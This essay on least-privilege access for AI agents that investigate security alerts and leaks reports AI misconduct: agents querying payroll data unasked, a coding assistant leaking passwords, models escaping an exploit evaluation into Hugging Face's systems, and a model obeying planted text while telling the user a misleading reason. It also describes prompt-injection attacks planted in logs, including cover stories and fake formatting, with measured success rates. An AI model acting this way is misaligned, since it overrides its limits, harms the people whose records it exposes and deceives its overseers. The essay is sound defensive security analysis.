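# Least-privilege access for AI agents that read investigation data

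## What an investigation agent's account is and why its data is sensitive

An investigation agent is an AI model that gathers and weighs evidence for an inquiry by calling tools, such as log queries and document search. Companies use them to sort security alerts and look into suspected leaks by employees. The agent reaches the organization's records through a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The agent can open anything that account can open, and so can anyone who gains control of the agent.

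Least privilege is the rule that a program or person should have only the access its current task requires. Engineers have applied it to ordinary software for half a century. It suits investigations badly, because an investigator seldom knows at the outset which records will matter. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

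### One alert, from trigger to verdict

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Its detection tools raise more alerts than its analysts can investigate, and most of the alerts are false. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a small agent for the early part of these investigations in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They included shortened versions of its intermediate outputs, so readers can follow what the agent read.

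The alert in the experiment was just two words, "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query first counted the events in a network intrusion detector's records and listed the busiest addresses. A language model used that overview to draw up a search plan, which always included a keyword search through the login and system logs and could add up to four ready-made queries and one database query that the model wrote itself. Ordinary program code then ran the plan, accepting only database queries that read within a set time window and returned at most five rows. In one of the printed plans, the model searched for strings such as "password", with the stated aim of finding plaintext credentials. A second call to the model summarised the findings, and a third gave the verdict. The printed verdict is "malicious", with a confidence of 0.9, mainly because someone had failed to log in as the user "daryl" 286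 times.

With only the alert and the overview, none of the four models tested identified the attack in 100 runs each. With the searches, they identified it in 81 to 100 runs out of 100, depending on the model. The test covered one attack on one web server, with an invented alert and fairly small models, so the percentages will not carry over to a working security center. The difference still clearly shows why an agent of this kind needs to read investigation data.

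Eilertsen and colleagues gave their agent a fixed extract, half an hour of logs around the alert, so they didn't have to decide what else it could open. A commercial agent runs inside live systems. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when, for instance, an employee reports an email as phishing. It first uses its account's credential to open the alert and assign it to itself. It then uses the credential to fetch the email's metadata and to read the message body, which Microsoft lists as separate permissions. The agent can then search all the security data sources available to it for related activity. Finally, it writes its verdict back into the system, which requires permission to manage alerts. It closes false alarms on its own and leaves real attacks open for an analyst.

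At each of these steps, the mail system or log store checks whether the credential has the right permission. The permission applies to a kind of record, such as email content, and isn't limited to a particular alert. Human analysts have worked under the same arrangement. According to Topedia's *New Defender XDR permission scopes access to user-reported malware and phishing emails* (2026), staff who reviewed the emails behind an alert needed read access to all email in the organization until a change that Microsoft planned to finish rolling out in May 2026.

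An agent that starts whenever an alert fires needs its permissions at any hour. The simplest way to provide them is standing access, which an account holds whether or not a task needs it. Microsoft lets customers run the triage agent under an identity created for it, which the company recommends, or under an existing user account. For a user account, Microsoft advises a long expiry date. It also warns that the account cannot use Privileged Identity Management or Temporary Access Pass, which grant access for a limited time, because these features do not support long-running background work.

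### Other inquiries with the same shape

An insider-risk agent reviews alerts about how employees handle company data. Microsoft assigns its agent for data-leak alerts roles that include viewing content and downloading it. A bank's fraud agent reads transactions and customer records to judge whether a thief has taken over an account. An AI agent used by police searches case files, witness statements and the contents of seized phones. A document-review agent in a lawsuit reads whole departments' email to work out what the other side has a right to see.

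All of this work is divided into cases. Each case is a single inquiry with an identifier, subjects, a time window, and a start and end. An account with standing access covers every case, including closed ones and those unrelated to the agent's current task.

### What the records hold

Booth and colleagues list security as a likely use of agents and consider it higher-risk because security data is sensitive. The other kinds of investigation carry elevated risk for the same reason, though the harm depends on the record.

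Many people named in an investigation file have done nothing wrong. Most alerts are false, and even a correct one can draw attention to the wrong person. In the web server experiment, the verdict attaches the label "credential abuse" to daryl, although the evidence suggests that someone was trying to guess daryl's password. A colleague who read that line could easily think daryl was the attacker, and that kind of suspicion can last long after the case has closed.

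Exposing a file may do more harm to victims, witnesses and informants. A file can contain the new address of someone who has left a violent partner. It can also identify an informant without naming them, if it records something that only three people knew.

Lawyers' papers pose a different problem. Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer from the opposing side. If a memo about the weak points of a case leaks, a judge can order the opponent to return it but can't erase what the opponent learned from it.

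Logs often contain working credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that API keys and access tokens, which programs use to access other programs, are often left unprotected in logs and configuration files. Many of them work for anyone who has them, so a program that can only read a log can gain the ability to change or delete things in another system. This can happen without an attacker. NIST notes that an agent pursuing its goal may find abandoned credentials and use them to widen its own access.

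The data is also sensitive because the inquiry is secret, and a subject who learns of it can delete files, move money or agree on a story with others. For this reason, US law forbids a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government from telling the customer. In such cases even the existence of the investigation is secret, and an intruder can discover it without opening a document if a search for a person's name returns a hit.

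### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the design principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main reason given was that limiting a program's access limits the damage it can do. The paper added that if a question of misuse arises, there are fewer programs to audit because fewer held the privilege.

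The least access an agent needs depends on how its job is defined. An agent that triages all phishing reports arguably needs read access to everyone's mail, because anyone may report a message, but an agent working on one case needs only the mailboxes that the case concerns. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* defines the job by role. It cites least privilege as a reason to run the insider-risk agent under its own identity, with the permissions that alert triage requires, instead of an administrator's full set. This improves on using the administrator's account, but it still doesn't limit access to what each case requires.

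*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) ties an agent's privileges to its current task. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project's tracker. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Nobody can write this policy at installation, because it depends on what the user later asks for.

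Enforcing any policy takes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may have what it asks for. A service account with a valid credential always passes authentication, but this settles little, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. It shows which agent sent the request but not whether the agent may make that request for this person and this task.

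The outcome can be wrong even when both checks pass. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

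The user had no right to write to that file and in effect used the compiler's right. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for a party who lacks that authority. An investigation agent can be tricked in the same way, since it takes requests from one set of people and reads with the permissions of its own account.

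### Prompt injection

The user at Tymshare had to be a customer with permission to run the compiler. An outsider can attempt the same thing with an investigation agent just by getting it to read some text. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

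Databases have long had a similar-looking weakness, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can fix this with queries that keep commands and data separate, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's rules and the applicant's CV as one run of text and uses all of it to predict the next token, a small piece of text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness.

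Investigation agents routinely read hostile text. A real phishing email comes from an attacker, and logs can contain attackers' text too. Someone attacking a web server chooses the user name typed at the login prompt and the address requested, and the server records both. Surapani and colleagues make the point more generally, noting that an agent needs authorization to read an inbox and that the messages inside can supply adversarial instructions.

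An operator can't rely on telling the model to stay within its case, because that instruction would sit in the same text as the attack, and the model would have to favor the right one every time. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a hundred attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers can improve on chance by searching systematically for wording that works. Training and filtering are worth having because they lower the success rate. But an ordinary access check refuses the same forbidden request however often someone repeats it or rewords the reason, and a model isn't guaranteed to.

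An investigation agent has to read hostile text while holding some privileges, so the limit on those privileges has to sit outside the model. David C relays a simple alternative, which is to drop the model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing. This would cripple an agent that investigates phishing, because once it opened a stranger's email it would have only the stranger's access and could no longer look up who else in the company had received the message.

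### Why read-only access can do harm

A read-only account cannot alter or delete data, but it can still expose it. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorized reading first among security violations, ahead of tampering with information and blocking its use, and they note that an intruder can sometimes infer content just from the pattern of who uses what. An organization cannot make an informant's name secret again the way it can restore an overwritten file from a backup. The agent also copies what it finds into a summary, and if it can also send messages or fetch web pages, it can carry the material out of the organization. Surapani and colleagues treat even low-risk reads as actions that need authorization.

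Microsoft's triage agent can close alerts, so it is not strictly read-only. An attacker who took control of it through a phishing email might have it dismiss the report of that email as a false alarm.

Six national cyber agencies, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, because an attacker can use its legitimate access to steal data while the agent appears to work normally. The audit log may not help much, since it shows a trusted account doing what it has permission to do. The agencies advise organizations never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reading employees' mail to decide who is under attack or leaking information is hardly a non-sensitive task, so if an organization still uses an agent for it, limiting what the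 account can open matters even more.

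## Why these accounts are given broad read access

### Leads that run beyond the alert

Investigators want broad access because they discover which records matter by reading other records. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models investigate cyberattacks, describes how human analysts pick an account, address or file from an alert, retrieve the events connected to it, and start again from whatever looks suspicious. A model in one of the test runs worked the same way. It found a user's ID in the sign-in logs, searched two sets of email logs, and found a message number there that led to the answer. With access to only the sign-in logs, it would have found the ID but not the answer.

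*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attack an investigator can still prove as records disappear. The researchers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and placed them in 16.4 million log records, less than 0.07% of which were traces of the attackers. One investigation began with a web request that nobody had confirmed was suspicious. The sender's address led to a later request for a file, error2.aspx, and web server records showed which program had created it. The trail then led through several more programs to one that was sending data out of the network.

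In the ten attacks the researchers studied most closely, the full set of records could prove 97.3% of the attackers' actions. Records from the computers alone could prove 85.3%, and network records alone 37.3%. When some logs were kept for a shorter time, only 65.3% of the actions could be proved, so an agent limited to a narrow time window could miss evidence it needs. Across the whole collection, 70.1% of the provable actions needed at least two records read together, and the first record often gives little indication of where to find the second.

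Sometimes the finding is a link between cases. Two departments may each report a phishing email that looks like ordinary spam, and only someone who sees both reports will notice that the same attacker sent both emails. An agent that could read only one report would wrongly close it, even if it read that report perfectly.

### CLUE and the search for leakers

Anthropic (2026) described an agent built on this reasoning, CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), in a May blog post about its own security team. When an alert arrives, CLUE gathers context from Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses before an analyst sees it. It then labels the alert a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behavior, and adds a confidence score. Analysts can also ask it questions in plain English, which it answers by querying any of the logs the company considers critical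 to security. A coordinating model directs other models to run queries in parallel, and an investigation takes three or four minutes.

The Slack messages show why broad access helps. A configuration change at an odd hour looks like an intrusion until someone finds the conversation in which engineers planned the maintenance. Few people listing the records needed for configuration alerts would think to include that conversation.

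A CLUE session averages 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries. Over 30 days the system ran roughly 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls. Anthropic estimates this work would have taken people 1,870 hours. If the averages held for that month, the system handled about 1,100 sessions, or 36 a day. Nobody could sensibly approve 900 tool calls a day by hand, so either the account holds its access in advance or a program has to grant it.

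Anthropic also reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7%. All these figures are the company's own, from a post promoting its product. The team says accuracy is harder to measure than speed, and it is still working out how often CLUE catches something analysts would have missed and how often it misses something they would have caught. The 7% figure doesn't show how often CLUE misses real attacks, since analysts may never look closely at an attack it has labeled harmless.

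The team argued early on about how tightly to script the agent. Older security automation follows playbooks, in which an engineer writes out every step. When the team instead gave Claude tools and a goal, it often investigated in ways they would not have prescribed, and sometimes found context they would have missed. They decided to specify which tools the agent can use and which data it can reach, and to let it choose how to investigate.

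That argument supports letting the agent choose how to investigate more than it supports giving it broad access to data. An agent can choose its own steps just as freely when it can read only one case's records as when it can read a whole company's. So it matters a lot where the team drew the data boundary, and Anthropic does not describe the permissions of the account that CLUE uses. The boundary may also be expanding, because the team stores the transcript of every investigation and is making them searchable by Claude.

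There is an even stronger case for broad access in a leak investigation, because it starts without a suspect and so can't be limited to the leaker's messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information based on one unnamed person, OpenAI's security team feeds published articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether it has caught anyone. Such broad access also lets the tool read the messages of every employee who leaked nothing.

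### Breadth that nobody argued for

Many accounts have broad access for less defensible reasons. Microsoft's guidance on agent identity describes a team that gives a new agent a general "Reader" role because it is quick to set up and the agent only has to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Other teams grant administrator rights to get a pilot working and never reduce them. Temporary access also becomes permanent if nobody sets an expiry date.

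Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes this pattern in security operations centers, where early pilots often get read access to all logs and all cases. Six months later, the trial account still has the same access, and daily work depends on it. At a large financial firm, Patel reports, an agent queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved this, and the firm learned of it only from an audit. Patel doesn't name the firm, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is plausible because it requires only a vague instruction and an account that can read payroll data, with no attacker or malfunction.

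Sometimes the narrowest permission a product offers covers all logs or all mail, so the builder has to grant that much. Another weakness of ready-made roles is that the vendor can change them. In December 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally gave a role permission to read stored files, though its support staff were supposed to use that role only to view metadata.

Builders also reuse accounts. An existing service account with access to the log store saves them from requesting a new one, but the agent then gets every permission the account was granted for earlier jobs.

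Companies have long accepted that employees' accounts have more access than they need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that companies assigned access by role because working it out for each task was infeasible. Most of the excess went unused, so it was easy to ignore. An accountant who can open the security logs has little reason to, but an agent told to gather context does, and it can try every source it can access in a few minutes.

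### How much of the access goes unused

The most careful recent measurement covers cloud software in general, not agents. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications that run on AWS. Their program used each application's source code to identify its calls to cloud services, worked out the permission each call required, and compared the result with the permissions the developers had granted. Of the applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed, and the median application had nine permissions and needed one.

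The study also found that developers could remove 99.65% of all the permissions they had granted. That figure is so high because of a minority of applications. A developer can write an asterisk in place of a list and grant hundreds or thousands of permissions at once, so the median better reflects ordinary practice.

For an investigation agent, the asterisks that stand for data are the more worrying ones. In 354 of the 789 applications, a policy let the software use its permissions on any resource in the company's account. Under such a policy, a program with permission to read files can read every file store in the account, including those of unrelated applications. Functions can also get excess permissions when they share a policy, and 88.6% of the applications relied on a single policy for all their functions. In one task-management program, five functions each needed one permission, but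 all five had the same six.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub were over-privileged, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. The vendor's figure deserves less weight, since companies that sell access-management tools benefit from alarming numbers. None of these measurements covers investigation agents, but they do show that developers grant too much access even to ordinary code whose needs they could list in advance, and an agent's needs are much harder to list.

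### Need to know and need to share

US intelligence agencies have faced the same choice between restricted and broad access, and both have done them serious harm. Under their traditional "need to know" rule, an official had to have a security clearance and also need the particular information for the job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators concluded that agencies had held clues to the plot in separate files and never put them together. *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for Congress, traces what followed.

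A presidential commission on intelligence argued in 2005 that a rigid need-to-know rule could not work on a shared network, because whoever holds information can't tell when someone else will need it. This extends the investigator's argument to a whole government. Policy moved toward a need to share, and by 2009 a directive gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" and required them to make what they collected discoverable to authorized staff by automated search.

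Failures continued even so. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit after his father had warned a US embassy that he might have been radicalized. Some FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports, which supports giving broad access. But analysts at the center created to combine such reports also failed to connect them, and several said they struggled to search so much material on top of their daily work. Wider access would not have helped those analysts much, but a tool that could search continuously might have.

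The leaks began the next year. A single soldier in Iraq reportedly downloaded many thousands of State Department cables, which WikiLeaks and several newspapers published. The Nevada Appeal's *A return to silence in a post-WikiLeaks world?* reported that the cables were on a Defense Department network with 400,000 to 500,000 users, and that access to it had grown since 2001 to increase information sharing. After the leak, the State Department stopped putting its cables on that network. Edward Snowden later leaked NSA's *SID Mailbag* (2005), a staff newsletter item on the agency's efforts to share more.

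Michael Hayden, who ran both the NSA and the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that the direction was correct but that nobody had required the agencies to "do it stupidly." The WikiLeaks case supports his point. The soldier needed some of what was on the network, but it's hard to imagine a job that required copying thousands of cables. The Congressional Research Service notes press reports that government systems already had features to block or trace large downloads, but that nobody had switched them on. An agent's account with standing access to every case is in the same position as that soldier's.

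### The duty to minimize

European Union (EU) law also limits access to personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Organizations must apply that limit by default, including to the data's accessibility. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police investigating crimes.

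The purpose is hard to define. A company that states its purpose as "protecting our systems" can argue that an agent needs everyone's mail, but that access is clearly excessive for finding out who sent and received one phishing message. The regulation refers to each specific purpose, which favors the narrower reading, though it doesn't forbid a broad search when an inquiry needs one.

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), which sets rules for American police data, opens with the need for timely and secure access to data "wherever and whenever", and also requires least privilege. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) notified agencies in July that a new version of the policy had taken effect and that it applies to every contractor and private entity with access to the data, which would include a company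 supplying an AI agent. The bulletin lists least privilege among the subjects in which ordinary users need training, and defines such a user as "a user, but not a process". An agent is a process, so the training requirement does not cover it, and whoever configures its account has to apply least privilege for it.

### How many investigations fail for each cut

People who favor broad access expect many more investigations to fail if an organization reduces what an agent can read by a given amount, while people who favor narrow access expect only a few more to fail.

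The FBI has tightened its own searches, but nobody has counted the threats missed as a result, if there were any. Section 702, a surveillance law, lets it search intercepted foreign communications for Americans' names, and since April 2024 each such search has needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The count had already fallen from 2,964,643 searches in 2021 to 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record. The FBI reported 5,518 for 2024, but Just Security points out that it failed to track all its searches that year, so the true number is unknown. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found far fewer improper searches than before. Several officials told investigators they feared that staff were now skipping searches they should run and could miss threats. The review did not examine why searches had declined.

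Noyan comes closer to measuring the tradeoff at each level of restriction. The experiment applied successively tighter limits to 100 invented office tasks, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. The share of access removed is weighted so that risky permissions count more than harmless ones.

| Limit on the agent | Access removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
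| None | 0% | 0 of 100 |
| Only what the department may use | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Also only what a model predicts the task needs | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| Also no reading the database together with web requests or outside email | 85.0% | 28 of 100 |

The first limit leaves almost no tasks without the access they need. The prediction model then removes twice as much excess risk as the first limit but leaves 21 more tasks short, and the final ban removes another 0.6 percentage points and leaves five more short. The exact numbers won't transfer to investigations, because the tasks were synthetic, no agent attempted them, and some of the access removed was needed. Noyan traces about a third of the remaining excess risk to the single permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Finer permissions might therefore achieve the same reduction while leaving fewer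 tasks short.

The effect of removing records also depends on which ones are removed. Wang and colleagues deleted selected records that proved one of the attacker's actions, and the share of provable actions fell from 97.3% to 85.3%. When they deleted the same number of background records, the share did not fall. They knew the answer when they chose the records, which nobody running a live investigation does. Wu and colleagues' agent scored 0.260 out of 1 with the logs from the period of one attack and 0.248 with the logs of all eight attacks. The extra data didn't help, but here too someone had already picked out the right period, and the questions often mentioned the time.

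An organization can measure how often narrower access causes failures by rerunning closed cases with both the narrower and the broad account. It needs both because agents often fail even when they can read everything. Across all the conditions Wang and colleagues tested, their agents retrieved enough evidence for only 44.3% of the actions that the available records could prove. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes reporting task success together with the share of granted access that the agent used, so that readers can see when a successful agent had far too much access.

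Averages can mislead here too. When Wang and colleagues removed the network records, the share of provable actions that the agents' reports supported with sufficient evidence fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, and newly supported actions offset most of the loss. In the error2.aspx case, one agent lost a finding even though the evidence for it remained. The agent queried the web logs, which were no longer available, and never retrieved the server records that showed where the file came from.

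## How an agent is compromised and how much it could then read

An organization can rerun closed cases to learn how many investigations a narrower account would spoil. To judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, it also needs to know the broad account's exposure, which is the number of records a compromised agent could read before someone stops it. Exposure depends on how the organization lost control of the agent, and narrower access helps much more in some situations than in others.

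### Four ways to lose control

Planted text usually hijacks one session. The attacker never holds the agent's credential and has to work through the model, using that session's tools. If the session can open only one case, no planted text can make it open another. The attacker loses control when the session ends, but the text remains in place. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions that sit in stored logs until an analyst asks a model about them, so a single line could hijack every session that retrieves it.

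An attacker who steals the agent's credential can query the log store or case system directly, as fast as it responds, so training the model to resist manipulation doesn't help. The attacker keeps this access until the credential expires or someone revokes it. Narrow permissions and a short credential lifetime both limit the loss, while the long expiry date that Microsoft advises for triage agents on user accounts makes it worse.

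An attacker who takes over the agent's host, the computer or cloud platform it runs on, gets every credential stored there and can see every case the agent works on from then on. The attacker may also be able to take over other agents. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed just one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. Narrow credentials help less here, because an attacker on the host can request new ones in the agent's name. They help only if a component outside the host checks that each request is for a real case.

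An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker, as when the agent in Patel's account queried payroll data during a phishing investigation. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the settings stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. It read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Denying it access would probably have stopped it, since it was only looking for a file.

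When refused access, some agents look for a way around the refusal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an evaluation that SANS, a security training organization, identifies as ExploitGym. The models broke out of the test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research firm Forrester traces the first step of the escape to a proxy that OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages. An investigation agent is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, because these models were given a goal that rewarded exploitation and were set up to refuse fewer requests. Still, the case shows that an access limit should hold up against an agent actively trying to get past it.

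### Planting text in a log

For LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a researcher on the security company's SpiderLabs team planted text in logs from a web server, a remote-login service and Windows. The text went into fields that anyone can fill in without a valid password, such as the user name in a failed login. The researcher then had a different model summarize each type of log. Every summary gave a false source address and didn't mention the change, as the planted text had instructed. The Windows summary also wrongly placed the failed login on a payroll computer, which could lead an analyst to investigate a machine nobody had touched.

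Length limits gave little protection. The researcher found documentation that gave the maximum length of a Windows user name as 20 characters, but the log recorded 120 characters in that field and another 120 in the field beside it. LevelBlue reports one success for each type of log, so the demonstrations prove that the attack is possible but don't show how often it works.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the success rate. They generated 200 log entries for each test condition, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing, and added planted text to one field of each of those 120. A small and now old OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarize it, or recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of text:

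- a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim to speak for someone in authority, such as the security team's administrator
- imitation formatting, which made the log entry appear to end and a verdict appear to follow
- an order dressed up to look like encoded data

They tried each kind of text with no defense and with three different defenses. The first wrapped every field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags and forced the model's output into a fixed form. The table shows the success rates of the most effective attack on labeling and the most effective attack on summaries, followed by the average across every kind of text and every task.

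| Defense | False authority, labeling | Imitation formatting, summarizing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and fixed-form output | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The published averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of attack that an attacker would soon drop. Fake encoding never worked on any task, and the blunt order never worked on labeling and seldom worked on anything else. Under the last defense, the other two kinds together succeeded 23.5% of the time, about twice the published average.

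Summaries were the most vulnerable to manipulation, which is a problem for an agent that mainly produces summaries of evidence. The manipulated summaries rarely called an attack benign outright, and most omitted it or played it down. A monitor that looked only for wrong labels would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools, so the planted text could change its conclusions but not what it opened. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools to read records and issue commands, then had them work as debugging agents on realistic cloud logs and error reports containing 32 hidden attacks. A test program intercepted the commands before they ran. Each model faced each attack five times under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model per prompt.

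When the prompt allowed the models to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told them to report their findings and carry out no fixes, Llama still obeyed the planted text in 30.0% of trials, but no other model exceeded 1.9%. Neither Claude model ever ran an attacker's program, even under a third prompt that told the models to carry out fixes directly.

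The low rates under the report-only prompt are encouraging, since many investigation agents work under a similar instruction. But Shah counted only commands on a list of dangerous commands, such as changing permissions or stealing credentials. The count would have missed an extra search through other people's case files, which is what an attacker would want from an investigation agent. Planted text could also affect a model that didn't obey it. Sonnet never issued the attacker's command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials, compared with none when the logs were harmless.

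Microsoft's commercial scanner for planted text caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text once Shah removed the log formatting around it. The paper recommends giving agents as few tools as possible, because an agent that can only read cannot change permissions or run an attacker's program. That is good advice, but it doesn't protect the records the agent reads.

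Other experiments have produced very different rates. Karanjai and colleagues tested three production models on 12,847 log entries and report an average attack success rate of 83.4% without defenses. Splitting the planted text across several entries, which defeats filters that check entries one at a time, worked 76.4% of the time. With layered defenses, 8.4% of attacks succeeded. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* found a 16.1% success rate over 2,250 runs with five open models that summarized security logs. The experiments used different models, planted text and definitions of success, so an organization cannot use these figures to predict how its own agent would fare.

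### How newer models do

The best models now resist most planted instructions. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic later described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an external benchmark of this kind.

A 2% success rate is still useful to someone who sends the same phishing email to many companies. Gray Swan also ran a public contest on an earlier generation of models, and participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, and attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the contest ended.

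*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes the test closest to an investigation agent's work. Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite triaged alerts in a simulated company. Planted instructions had little effect, causing Flash-Lite to close one alert and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model play an attacker who could write in the fields a real intruder controls, see the verdict, and try again.

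This attacker succeeded with cover stories, such as an invented approval for urgent repair work. Among the alerts that Flash-Lite had not already closed by mistake, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. With Gemini 4, it got 17% closed on the first attempt, only about four of 24 alerts, and no others in up to three more attempts. A warning to treat log fields as data can't prevent this, because a cover story is data. CLUE similarly clears an alert when it finds a Slack conversation about planned maintenance, and a false explanation in the right place can look just like a true one.

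Canale's attacker wanted alerts closed, while Reco, a security vendor, tested whether planted text could make a current model read something it had no reason to read. Reco put a note in a sales record instructing Claude Fable 5 to look up deals with a different company. The model's instructions said to treat text in records as passive data and to flag any commands it contained. Fable ran the search anyway and told the user it was checking for an existing deal. This is a single example from a company with products to sell, but it shows how broad access can turn a small lapse into a leak. The search worked because the account could open the other company's records. Had the account been limited to one customer's records, the same search would have returned nothing.

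Attacks that researchers tune to one product can succeed much more often than benchmark averages suggest. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, the startup Tenet demonstrated an attack that began with a request that a website's firewall was certain to block. The firewall copied the request word for word into its log. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the request. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and redirected the victim's web domain. Tenet also had one AI session attack another and found that each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

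Two months earlier, Tenet had planted fake error reports and found that AI assistants at more than 100 organizations ran its harmless test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results. Even so, it would be unwise to set up an investigation account assuming that nobody will ever hijack the agent.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

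The largest theft of this kind so far happened in August 2025, when someone stole credentials held by the AI chatbot Drift without tricking a model. Drift is owned by the sales software company Salesloft, and companies use it on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without a password. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

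Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of what the intruder did with the company's stolen token. The intruder first logged in on the evening of August 12 and, a second later, requested a list of every type of record in the company's Salesforce system. Over the next two days the intruder counted the accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up how many requests the system would allow. On August 16 the intruder counted the support cases, and on August 17 ran a bulk export that copied their text in three minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder then deleted the export job to hide the evidence.

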